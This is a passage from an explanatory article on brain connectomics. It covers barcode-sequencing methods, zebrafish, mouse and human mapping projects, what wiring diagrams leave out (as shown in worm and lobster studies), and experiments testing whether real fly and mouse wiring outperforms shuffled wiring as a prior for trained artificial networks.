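Sequencing could replace much of the imaging. Researchers use a virus to give each neuron a short random string of RNA as a barcode, and the neuron carries copies of it along its axon. In an early version, MAPseq, researchers cut out the regions that axons might reach and sequenced the RNA there to find where each neuron sends its signals. Such experiments can now cover more than 100,000 neurons. BARseq, which Zador's laboratory helped develop, reads the barcodes in place in the tissue, along with RNA from the cell's own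 genes.

Knowing that an axon reaches a region doesn't show which cells it contacts there. Connectome-seq, a method from 2026, reads RNA barcodes at individual synapses, where two barcodes found together identify a connected pair of neurons. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that sequencing could map detailed connections for only hundreds of neurons, because it was hard to get barcodes to synapses and read them there.

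Sequencing loses most of a neuron's shape, and also the position of each synapse unless researchers read the barcodes in place. These losses matter little for copying wiring rules, because a table of connections between cell types needs only the type of each cell and a large, unbiased sample of connected pairs. Avoiding bias may be harder than collecting a large sample, since viruses infect some kinds of neuron more readily than others.

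### Vertebrate maps under way in late 2026

The larval zebrafish brain, which has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, is the closest to being fully mapped. Researchers have imaged the whole brain at synaptic resolution several times, and software has traced the neurons and marked the synapses in one set of images. In September 2025, proofreading was still going on, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected the first finished map within one to two years.

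The largest mouse projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the brain and ten times the volume of MICrONS. They belong to BRAIN CONNECTS, which the National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. A Harvard-led team that includes Google Research is mapping the hippocampus on a budget of $33 million. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have disrupted the Harvard project's funding in early 2025, though the technical work appeared to continue without it. The Allen Institute leads another project, on the loop that links the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, which received about $6.1 million in its first year. At the Harvard project's cost per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.65 billion. This estimate is based on a budget that a funder agreed to, not a forecast, but the budget also covers tool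 development, so a later project might cost less.

The British laboratory that helped lead the male fly map has a publicly funded project whose title includes the phrase "from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse and beyond" (UKRI, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*).

Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images used in FlyWire, has a $19 million effort at the University of Vermont that aims to build a pipeline for smaller electron microscopy projects requested by other researchers, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (6 October 2026). The projects will be comparative. A few matching blocks of tissue from mice of different ages might reveal more about a prior than one complete adult brain, at a small fraction of the cost.

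### Forecasts for mouse, monkey and human brains

Estimates for when a whole mouse brain could be mapped range from the end of this decade to about 2040. In 2023, Wellcome recommended aiming for 10 to 15 years, or 2033 to 2038, and its longest estimate would end in 2040. Payne's five-year timeline would end in December 2029. He plans to increase the volume of tissue about tenfold every year, but a whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the PRISM pilot, so reaching it would take almost five years at that pace without setbacks. He had planned to publish the pilot in early 2025, and Zanichelli and colleagues were still calling it recent that autumn. The 2030s seem a more reasonable expectation.

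In *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), Abbott, Bock and colleagues reported that an advisory committee for the US BRAIN Initiative, on which several of them sat, had named a whole mouse connectome as a transformative project. The Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2* (2021) called it "the next logical step" after the fly. In September 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was still the cubic millimetre from MICrONS. Software has improved faster than forecasters expected, however. If that continues, the remaining obstacles will be staining and slicing a whole brain, buying enough microscopes and finding funding.

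At the same resolution, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, those of a marmoset brain about 12, and those of a macaque brain about 208. If costs grew in proportion, even Payne's most optimistic estimate of $10 million for a mouse would become $2 billion for a macaque and more than $20 billion for a person.

Proofreading a whole human brain would take about 300 billion person-hours at the rate experts managed in H01, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post. Its plan for scanning a human brain needs 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak, about as many as one large factory employs. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine facilities the size of semiconductor plants, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel. The SYNAPSE consortium aims to image an entire human brain using X-rays from about ten synchrotrons, which are large particle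 accelerators. Its planned resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to show where cells lie and where long bundles of axons run, but too coarse to show synapses.

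## What does a wiring diagram leave out?

If someone finishes a map of a whole mouse brain in the 2030s, it will contain every neuron and, with luck, most of the synapses. It won't show how strongly a synapse acts, how easily a neuron fires, or how either changes when the mouse learns. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that modellers have to choose such values themselves, and that their choices can determine whether real wiring appears to beat shuffled wiring.

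The worm *C. elegans* is the best animal for finding out how much a wiring diagram leaves out, because researchers have had its diagram since 1986. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be enough. Biologists have now measured enough of the worm's activity to check whether it is enough.

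### Strength, sign and speed

How much one synapse affects the next cell depends on how reliably it releases neurotransmitter, how many receptors can bind it, and where on the dendrite the synapse sits. Images show part of this. Modellers can count the synapses between two neurons and measure the size of each, and larger synapses are usually stronger. Measuring strength directly requires putting electrodes into both neurons, making one fire and recording the voltage change in the other, which is slow and covers only a few cells at a time. The review *Connectomes* (2026) warns that simulations estimate strength from synapse counts using an assumed relationship, and that the true relationship is probably not linear.

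The sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, is hard to determine from a wiring diagram. Software can predict a neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, but the sign also depends on the receiving cell's receptors. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that activating the worm neuron SAADL inhibits the neuron OLLR. SAADL releases acetylcholine, which excites many cells, but OLLR has a receptor that makes acetylcholine inhibitory. Some neurons also release transmitters with opposite effects. The worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide (a short protein fragment that works as a signal).

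Neurons also differ in excitability, meaning how easily they fire, and in their time constants, which describe how long an input keeps affecting them. Both depend heavily on ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Standard electron microscope images don't show which channels a cell has. Researchers measure the channels' combined effect by injecting current into a cell and recording its voltage. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly visual system had to get its values for excitability and time constants from training before it could predict which direction of motion each cell prefers.

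### Signals outside the mapped synapses

A gap junction is a cluster of channels that joins two neurons, letting current flow from one into the other without a neurotransmitter. The worm's maps include gap junctions, but not always consistently. Of four maps of individual worms, one has a very weak gap junction between the left and right AVD neurons, and the other three have no connection there. The large fly and mouse maps mostly leave gap junctions out because they are hard to recognise at those maps' resolution. To find them, researchers can stain for the proteins that form them, inject a dye small enough to pass through, or record from both cells at once.

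Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and many neuropeptides, often spread through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. They can strengthen some connections and weaken others, so one wiring diagram can support several working circuits. The images used to map wiring show some of the vesicles (small packets) that hold these chemicals, but not which chemical is inside or which cells will respond.

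The still images show glia but not their activity. Glia clear away neurotransmitter and regulate the ions around neurons, which affects how easily neurons fire. Nobody knows how much detail about glia a simulation needs. The brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues lists glia, gap junctions and neuromodulators as features whose importance researchers still have to establish by experiment.

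### Activating the worm's neurons one by one

Randi and colleagues measured directly how signals travel through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons each contained a protein that responds to purple light and an indicator that glows when the neuron is active. Coloured labels let them identify individual neurons. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at one neuron for a third to half a second and recorded the activity of the others. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

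In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. A neuron was more likely to respond if it was directly connected to the activated one, and less likely the more steps lay between them. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs passed a test for a reliable lack of response.

A missing response alone doesn't refute the map, because signals can travel by indirect routes that cancel or reinforce one another. So the team simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the map, their signs from gene expression, and timing from common assumptions. They compared each pair's predicted and measured responses using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was below zero, so the simulation did worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

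The mismatch could have come from wrong strengths and signs, so the team let the simulation use whichever ones best matched the measurements, without letting it add connections missing from the map. Agreement improved but was still poor. Agreement with the wiring diagram was also better in 18 mutant worms that have less "wireless" signalling because they lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other modulators from their vesicles.

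But agreement was poor even in the mutants, so wireless signalling explains only part of the gap. Errors in the model's assumptions about timing could explain more. The worms were also unusual, since the added genes slowed their crawling from an average of 0.15 millimetres per second to 0.03 or less, and the team held them still during the recordings. The same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign.

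The clearest cases don't rely on the model. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all weak. Judging by the wiring, activating it should not affect three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, but all three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and the shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four mapped worms. A screen for similar cases found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely without wires. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as signals between other pairs, and some arrived within a second, although biologists usually think of neuropeptides as slow.

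Randi and colleagues then tried to predict which neurons are active together when nobody is stimulating the worm. Raw synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did better, and the measured responses did best. Later modellers can use those measurements as a target. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a small core of neurons involved in movement. Its developers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map in the same format as the measurements.

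### The worm's second network

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) uses three kinds of data to map which neurons could signal to which others through neuropeptides. A laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations showed which neuropeptides activate which receptors, and the team kept 92 pairs of genes whose products interact at low concentrations. Measurements of gene activity in single cells showed which neurons make each neuropeptide and which make its receptor. Finally, the team needed to know how far the neuropeptides travel.

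They inferred how far neuropeptides travel. If a neuropeptide could reach only the neurons touching the cell that released it, then every neuron with a given receptor should touch a neuron that makes the matching neuropeptide. For 21 of the 23 receptors they could check, at least one neuron with the receptor touched no such neuron. For example, the neuropeptide CAPA-1 comes only from a pair of neurons in one layer of the worm's main nerve ring, but neurons in all four layers have its receptor. The team therefore assumed that neuropeptides spread at least within a bundle of nerve fibres, and perhaps throughout a body region such as the head.

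| Network | Share of possible connections present |
|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines (such as dopamine and serotonin) | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptides, within a nerve bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, within a body region | 44% |

Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a synapse and a neuropeptide link, which is about 5% of the neuropeptide links even under the narrower assumption. Neuropeptide signals also reach cells that the synaptic network does not. For example, two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses but exchange neuropeptide signals with much of the nervous system.

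These are possible links, inferred from chemistry and gene activity, so the 34% isn't the share of neurons that do influence one another. Randi and colleagues found only 6% of pairs reliably connected by any route, though their test was strict. The two studies agree in places, since the AVD neurons are prominent in both. Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signalling in large brains. Randi and colleagues note that diffusion suits an animal as small as a worm, and that greater distances in mammals might limit the speed or range of these signals.

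Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues reconstructed this network largely from a list of which genes each neuron switches on, using anatomy only to set limits on distance. Like a table of wiring rules between cell types, this list would easily fit in a genome. The network is missing from the wiring diagram, but it might be easier to copy than the wiring.

### Many settings, one rhythm

In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives stomach muscles. Three kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order, starting with the pacemaker group AB/PD, followed by LP and then PY. All the chemical synapses between them are inhibitory, and LP and PY fire by rebounding after the pacemaker silences them. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the synapses and neurons must be tuned to produce this rhythm.

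They simulated a version with one model neuron of each kind and seven synapses. They had five versions of the AB/PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures of ion channels. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the other three could take six, from zero up to a strength that nearly clamps the receiving cell's voltage. They ran every combination:

$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 20{,}250{,}000\ \text{circuits}.$$

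About 4 million of these circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, which required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a realistic rhythm with some set of synapses. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range, but the one from LP to PY had to be weak.

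Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning many different settings give the same behaviour. The simulations also showed the reverse, that circuits with identical synapses produced quite different rhythms when their neurons had different ion channels. Some rhythms had a silent neuron or the wrong firing order. So a modeller could not predict the circuit's rhythm from a perfect map of its synapses, even one that included their strengths.

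Twenty years later, Marder's laboratory built 100 different models of the circuit that all produced a normal rhythm (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*). The team then changed either the ion channels or the synapses by random amounts, up to removing or doubling each one, and checked whether the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the ion channels. Part of the difference may be because each test altered 27 ion channel values but only 7 synaptic ones. Still, in this circuit, the ion channel properties that a wiring diagram omits matter at least as much as the synaptic properties it approximates.

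Degeneracy may be less extreme in a living animal than in these simulations. Real circuits have to keep working when neuromodulators change them, and Prinz and colleagues accept that this requirement would rule out some of the solutions.

### When recordings settle the question

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how much a modeller with a perfect set of synaptic weights could still get wrong. They used simulated networks so that they would know the answer. One network, the "teacher", stands in for the brain, and a "student" network has the same synaptic weights but starts with the wrong settings for its individual neurons. In simplified form, each neuron $i$ in either network follows

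$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\, r_j + I_i(t), \qquad r_i = g_i\,\phi(x_i + b_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the neuron's internal state, similar to a voltage, and $r_i$ is its firing rate. $J_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $I_i$ is input from outside the network. The function $\phi$ stays near zero for weak input and rises as input gets stronger. The gain $g_i$ sets how steeply the neuron responds, and the bias $b_i$ sets how easily it becomes active. The two networks have the same connection weights $J_{ij}$ but different gains and biases, which training adjusts in the student.

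When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with different activity inside. A tiny circuit shows why. Neurons A and B both receive a signal $u$, respond in proportion to it, and each have ten synapses of equal strength onto neuron C, which gives the output. C's input is

$$10\,g_A u + 10\,g_B u.$$

If the teacher has $g_A = 1.5$ and $g_B = 0.5$, C receives $20u$. C also receives $20u$ in a student with the two values swapped, so the student performs perfectly even though both of its gains are wrong. Any pair of gains that adds up to 2 gives the same result.

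Recording A is enough to determine B's gain too. If A's gain is 1.5, B's has to be 0.5. This inference needs the map, because if the number and strength of B's synapses were unknown, a B with low gain and strong synapses would look the same from outside as one with high gain and weak synapses.

The same reasoning works in larger networks. Let $e_j(t)$ be the error in the student's firing rate for neuron $j$. Suppose the student reproduces the activity of a recorded neuron $i$ exactly and has the right gain and bias for it. While that neuron is active, its total input must be right as well, so

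$$\sum_j J_{ij}\, e_j(t) = 0.$$

Each recorded neuron adds an equation like this, which limits how wrong the student can be about the unrecorded neurons. Neurons in a network tend to vary together, so the student's errors may vary in far fewer independent ways than there are neurons. If so, a modest number of recordings can rule out nearly all of the errors. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to make the rest of the student's activity match the teacher's, and their theory can identify the most useful neurons to record. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* likewise summarizes this theory as showing that one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity and that a few recordings can remove the ambiguity.

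This is encouraging for projects such as MICrONS, which recorded from the same tissue that it mapped. But the student starts with exactly correct weights, which no modeller has. Real maps supply synapse counts and a predicted sign, and they omit whole channels of communication. Randi and colleagues fitted the worm's wired connections to recordings of nearly every neuron in the head, but agreement was still poor, partly because the real worm has connections that the simulation lacked.

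### Adding the missing measurements

Several of the omissions look temporary. Researchers already stain for synapse proteins when they map expanded tissue with LICONN. In principle, the same approach could label receptors, gap junctions and neuropeptides in the mapped tissue. Each extra label takes more staining and imaging, which in practice limits how many a project can use across a whole brain.

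The other way is to measure a property once for each cell type and apply it to every cell of that type on the map. For the worm, *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) gives modellers a better basis than synapse shape for judging whether a connection excites or inhibits. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of mouse primary visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons. It combines wiring data with separate measurements of synapses between cell types and of each type's electrical behaviour. They trained it on brief responses to moving stripes, and it generalised to new contrasts and natural scenes.

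Averages for a cell type miss the differences between individual cells, which matter much more for an emulation than for a prior. But Prinz and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about averaging. If each animal reaches a working rhythm through its own combination of settings, the average of many working combinations may not work.

### What a retrained copy can do without

An engineer who wants a prior will retrain the network anyway, so training can find many of the missing values, including ion channel settings. *Jaxley* (2025) introduced a simulator that can calculate gradients through detailed models of neurons, and used it to train a network to recognise handwritten digits by adjusting 55,000 ion channel settings and 51,000 synaptic weights together. The solution needn't match any animal's. Degeneracy makes it hard to recover a particular brain from its map, but it helps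 here because there are many good solutions for training to find.

The lobster circuit gives a rough idea of how much the wiring contributes to such a search. With the layout fixed and everything else drawn at random from Prinz and colleagues' options, about one circuit in 45 produces a realistic rhythm, so a random search would need only about 45 tries on average. But the team had already chosen, from a database of nearly 1.7 million, model neurons that behave like the real ones in isolation. That supplied much of the physiology in advance, so an engineer with only the wiring would have to search longer.

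Missing connections are more serious than missing strengths, because training can only adjust the connections the engineer has included. A network limited to the mapped synapses has no route from the worm's RID neuron to the cells that RID affects by neuropeptide. Engineers could add such routes using gene expression data, or include a few signals that reach many neurons at once and use training to set their effects. They could also add gap junctions as two-way links between cells of the same type. Glia are probably the safest to leave out, but only because nobody has shown that an artificial network needs anything like them.

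A newborn colt's ability to walk depends on wiring, channel settings and chemistry that already work together. A network that copies only the wiring lacks this ability until it is trained, so the remaining benefit is that training might need less data.

A wiring diagram leaves out the rules by which synapses change, and this is the hardest omission to make up for. A plasticity rule determines which events strengthen or weaken a synapse, by how much, and under which chemical signals. An image shows synapses at one moment, after the rules have acted. Comparing maps of animals before and after learning would show where synapses had changed, but not what triggered the changes. The rules can't be inferred from the finished wiring either, because different rules can produce the same wiring. For example, the like-to-like wiring in the mouse's visual cortex could come from a Hebbian rule, but ordinary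 training also produced it in Ding and colleagues' artificial network.

It does no harm if training finds different connection strengths and ion channel values from the animal's. Learning rules are different, because they determine how much an animal learns from each experience. Zador argues that evolution shaped the ability to learn as well as innate behaviour. If so, a good part of the prior may be in the learning rules, and an engineer who copies a circuit's wiring and then trains it by backpropagation has replaced that part. This may not matter when data are plentiful, since backpropagation then works extremely well. But copied structure is supposed to help most when data are scarce, and the brain's own rules might be useful in that case.

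Engineers could also search for the learning rules. They would keep the wiring fixed, give each kind of connection an adjustable rule, and select the settings that let the network learn new tasks quickly. This repeats evolution's outer loop over a far smaller space. The rules are probably compact, perhaps a few numbers for each pair of connected cell types, because a genome has to specify them. But testing each candidate rule takes a whole course of learning.

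Experiments on the mushroom body, the fly's smell-learning centre, have given modellers a learning rule. When a Kenyon cell is active and dopamine arrives at the same place, the synapse from that cell onto an output neuron weakens. Liu's model uses the wiring map to determine which dopamine neurons reach which output neurons, and the rule to determine what they do there. Seven other quantities had not been measured, so Liu had to try 200 combinations of values for them. Neuroscientists have no comparably settled rule for the mammalian cortex, the part of the brain whose ability to learn engineers would most like to copy.

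## Does real brain wiring beat random wiring in an artificial network?

An engineer can test whether a circuit's wiring is useful without knowing what the circuit does. In a recurrent network, any neuron may send signals to any other, and a square table of weights records the strength of each connection. The engineer uses the brain map as a mask, fixing a weight at zero wherever the map has no connection, and trains the remaining weights on a task. The engineer trains a second network the same way, using a shuffled version of the map. If the real wiring is a good prior, the first network should do better.

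Network scientists call the shuffled version a null model. It keeps some properties of the real wiring and scrambles the rest, so if the real wiring performs better, we can conclude only that something in the scrambled part was useful.

### Shuffling four neurons

Suppose the map has four neurons and four connections: A→B, B→A, C→D and D→C. The crudest control draws four connections at random, perhaps A→B, A→C, A→D and B→C, which leaves A with no input and C and D with no output. The real wiring would probably beat that, but only because all of its neurons can both receive and send signals. Large random networks are misleading controls in a similar way, because nearly all their neurons have close to the average number of partners, whereas a real brain has a few hubs with many more.

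Degree-preserving rewiring removes this difference. A program picks two connections and swaps their targets, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. Every neuron still has one input and one output, but the two pairs now form a single ring, A→D→C→B→A. On a large map, the program makes many such swaps and rejects any that would duplicate a connection.

The swap also left the ring with no two-way connections, whereas every connection in the original wiring had a partner running the other way. So even this control changes several things at once, and a win over it doesn't show which of them mattered.

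### A fly's wiring learns to add

Cho and colleagues ran the test on the male fly map, giving each of the 25.6 million connections between its 166,700 neurons one adjustable weight with a random starting value. They ignored synapse counts and whether neurons excite or inhibit, so little of the fly's biology remained in the network except which neurons connect.

One task was addition, with sums up to 100. Signals to fixed groups of neurons encoded the two numbers, and after 64 rounds of activity the network had to pick one of 101 answers. The team trained it on 3,584 sums and tested it on 792 others, with no pair of numbers appearing in both sets, even in reverse order. The real wiring got 92.8% of the test sums right on average, compared with 67.9% for degree-preserving rewirings. Its four runs scored 99%, 97%, 96% and 79%, all above the best of the eight rewired runs, which scored 72%.

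The other task used a vocabulary of 100 words. The network received signals through the neurons that serve the fly's legs, for example strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement of the right front leg. The team compared the probabilities the network gave to two descriptions, one with the events in the right order and one with the order reversed, and did the same for the reversed scene. Guessing would pass this test 16.7% of the time. The real wiring passed it 61.6% of the time and the rewired versions 44.2%, averaged over four ways of attaching the words to the network. For one of those four, the team also compared the real wiring with 20 rewired versions. The real wiring scored 71.4% and the best rewired version scored 58.9%.

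A fly has no use for either skill, so the advantage probably comes from some general property of the wiring. The most obvious candidate is two-way connections, which disappeared in the four-neuron example. In the real map, 29.9% of connections have a partner running the other way, compared with only 0.5% after rewiring. Rewiring also shortened the average route from the leg neurons to the outputs from 2.55 steps to 1.38.

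There is independent evidence that short loops help. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026), Talpir and Schneidman trained all 4,096 possible networks of four neurons on each of the 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four inputs. Networks with more loops of two or three neurons could usually learn more of the functions. Adding three-neuron loops also improved sparse networks of up to 100 neurons, while networks built to spread signals quickly without such loops did badly. Talpir and Schneidman suggest that a loop acts as a short-term memory. That would be useful in the language task, where the fly network has to retain sensory input from the legs while it processes the question.

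If two-way connections explain the result, an engineer only needs to know how common they are in the fly (about 30%), not the full wiring map. Cho and colleagues propose controls that keep the two-way connections, but they did not run them.

Tuning may also explain part of the real wiring's lead. The team chose the training settings for the language task during development, with the words attached in one particular way, and doesn't say which wiring it used. If it used the real one, the settings may favour it. The scores are consistent with this. The real wiring led by 26 points with the words attached as in development, but by only 12 to 16 points with the other three ways. The rewired versions scored about the same in all four, so the extra lead came from the real wiring doing better under the conditions used for tuning. The real wiring still won in all four, so tuning probably doesn't explain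 the whole lead.

### An advantage that came from the starting values

A fairer comparison can also erase the advantage entirely. Dhiman trained Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly visual system to detect which way an edge is moving. In the first comparison, the real wiring and a random control both started from values learned in earlier training on the real wiring. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the control. Dhiman then made the comparison fairer in stages.

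| Starting values | Control wiring | Control's error minus real wiring's | Control's activity minus real wiring's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real wiring | Random | +0.184 | +1.206 |
| Same random values for both | Random | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| Same random values for both | Degree-preserving | 0.000 | −0.011 |

The network with real brain wiring no longer had lower error than the randomly wired one when both started from the same random values. It was also less active, which might have made it more efficient to run, but this difference shrank when the starting values matched and disappeared when the random wiring preserved each neuron's number of connections.

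Dhiman's experiment is a good demonstration that borrowed starting values can produce a false advantage. It is much weaker evidence about whether real wiring helps in the end, because Dhiman stopped training after 5 or 10 steps. The networks that started from random values had errors of about 0.52. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as in standard software, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5, so probably neither network had learned anything yet.

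The degree-preserving control also changed at most a third of the wiring, because it made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections and each swap changes two. (Cho's team made five swaps per connection, which left 0.6% of the wiring unchanged.) But the real wiring no longer had lower error than even the fully random control, so the limited rewiring can't explain the lost advantage. The two studies don't contradict each other, since one measured the very start of training and the other measured the end.

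### Three ways to tune a comparison

An unfair start can also come from the modeller, who has to choose the values that a map leaves out. Liu separates three ways of choosing them. Suppose there is one unmeasured setting, such as how easily a certain kind of cell fires, and the two wirings score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.70 |
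| Medium | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Under shared tuning, the modeller adjusts the setting until the real wiring works, which happens at "low", and uses the same value for the shuffled wiring. The real wiring wins by 0.20. Under separate tuning, each wiring gets its own best setting, and the real wiring's lead falls to 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Under data-constrained tuning, the modeller allows only settings that agree with measurements from living animals. If the measured setting is "high", the real wiring loses by 0.15.

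Shared tuning, which is current practice according to Liu, can favour the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference, because choosing the settings at which one network scores well also selects its lucky scores. To measure this effect, Liu compared two networks shuffled in the same way, with one labelled "real". Under shared tuning, the network labelled "real" led on average in all six kinds of comparison, by about 0.02 to 0.18.

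Liu then applied the protocols to models of fly circuits, including the mushroom body and the head-direction circuit.

| What the control scrambled | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Data-constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which output neurons get reward signals and which get punishment signals (mushroom body) | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Which Kenyon cells connect to which output neurons (mushroom body) | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
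| The whole head-direction circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | No data |

In the mushroom body model, a simulated fly learned 60 odours one after another, each paired with a reward or a punishment, and was scored on how accurately it remembered them at the end. Separate dopamine neurons carry the reward and punishment signals to different output neurons. Mixing up these routes made learning worse under every protocol, and the mixed version was not clearly better at any of the 200 combinations of settings.

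By contrast, rewiring the inputs to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference in 99% of the combinations. This is consistent with the fly-inspired hashing algorithm, which draws the same connections at random. Liu notes that these inputs do seem to affect how flies group odours, which the memory task doesn't test.

For the Kenyon cells' outputs, the real wiring's advantage survived separate tuning, the usual remedy in machine learning, but it reversed depending on the mix of active Kenyon cells. The real wiring did better when less than about 15% of the active cells belonged to α′β′, one of three subtypes, and tended to do worse when more than about 22% did. The α′β′ cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells and reportedly fire most easily, so their share of the active cells should be higher than 17.7%. But the simulated fly learned best when that share was low, so tuning until the model worked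 favoured shares that were probably too low.

Recordings can narrow the range further. Imaging by Chan and colleagues, which Liu uses, suggests that an average odour activates 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of the 1,771 cells of a second subtype and 7% of the 2,489 cells of the third. The α′β′ share is then

$$\frac{0.30 \times 917}{0.30 \times 917 + 0.10 \times 1771 + 0.07 \times 2489} \approx 0.44.$$

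At shares around this value, the model with the real wiring learned in only 1 of 120 combinations of settings, while one of the shuffled versions learned in 34% of them. Living flies do learn odours, so the model probably lacks something, and Liu leans towards this view too. We can't learn much about the fly from either the +0.09 or the −0.09.

The head-direction model has 155 neurons, and its main task is to keep a single patch of activity in place in the dark. The real wiring managed this in 42% of 400 combinations of settings, and the fully rewired versions never did. No independent measurements constrain the settings, so Liu could test the real wiring's advantage under only two protocols, and it held under both. The lead was smaller when Liu shuffled only the connections that push the patch round the ring, at 0.37 under shared tuning and 0.18 under separate tuning. Liu also reports that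 Yad and Nabila found shuffled compass wiring can hold a heading, though not on a ring, if training adjusts each neuron's gain separately, so enough training can apparently replace the layout.

For the visual system, Liu used a control that should be able to do almost as well as the real wiring. Rotating every connection by 180 degrees gives a network that treats an upside-down film exactly as the original treats an upright one. The original's typical error was 5.25, compared with 5.77 for a network that reports no motion. But with the values trained on the real wiring, the rotated network's error was 7.01. That was worse than the 5.74 of a network whose connection patterns Liu had scrambled, even though scrambling destroys the shapes of the circuit's filters. Another 20,000 training steps narrowed the gap, but the rotated network still did worse than the scrambled one. This supports Dhiman's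 objection to borrowed starting values and suggests that moderate retraining doesn't fix the problem.

### Paying for the wire

Long connections in a brain use more material and energy, a constraint that these comparisons ignore. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) took it into account in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*. They fed images through a model of the fly's eye into the FlyWire wiring and read the answer from the Kenyon cells. Training could weaken a connection but not strengthen it beyond its synapse count. The tasks included telling circles from stars and judging which of two colours had more dots.

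They estimated the amount of wire by multiplying the distance between each connected pair of cell bodies by the number of synapses between them, then adding this up over the whole brain. Rewiring connections without regard to distance raised accuracy on shapes from the real wiring's 64% to 70%, but used far more wire. Two milder shuffles that kept the real mixture of short and long connections did slightly worse than the real wiring.

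The team concludes that the fly's wiring is more accurate at matched total wire, but one of their controls contradicts this. They took a freely rewired network and deleted connections at random until its total wire matched the fly's, and this network was also more accurate than the real wiring. So the fly's wiring is more accurate only when compared with networks that are also biased toward short connections. Long connections did so well partly because signals had just three steps to get from the eye to the Kenyon cells, and in the freely rewired networks nearly every neuron was active after two.

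The fly's wiring seems well adapted to a shortage of wire, but a network simulated in software has no such shortage. The adaptation could matter more for chips that lay out each connection as a physical wire.

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) uses distance differently. Its networks are based on data from nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the MICrONS mouse. The starting weights came from how strongly pairs of neurons were active together, and a penalty during training discouraged connections between neurons that lay far apart in the real cortex. A network with all of these features got 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% right on three simple decision tasks.

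The starting weights helped most, and real positions did better than an artificial grid. But assigning the starting weights to the wrong neurons made no significant difference, so the benefit doesn't depend on copying individual cells. Drawing new weights at random from the same range of values reduced performance, which suggests that some overall pattern in the weights matters. The size of the gain is less convincing, because several of the comparison networks stayed near chance on tasks as simple as responding to one signal and withholding a response to another. Those networks may just have had a poor start.

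### Wiring that never changes

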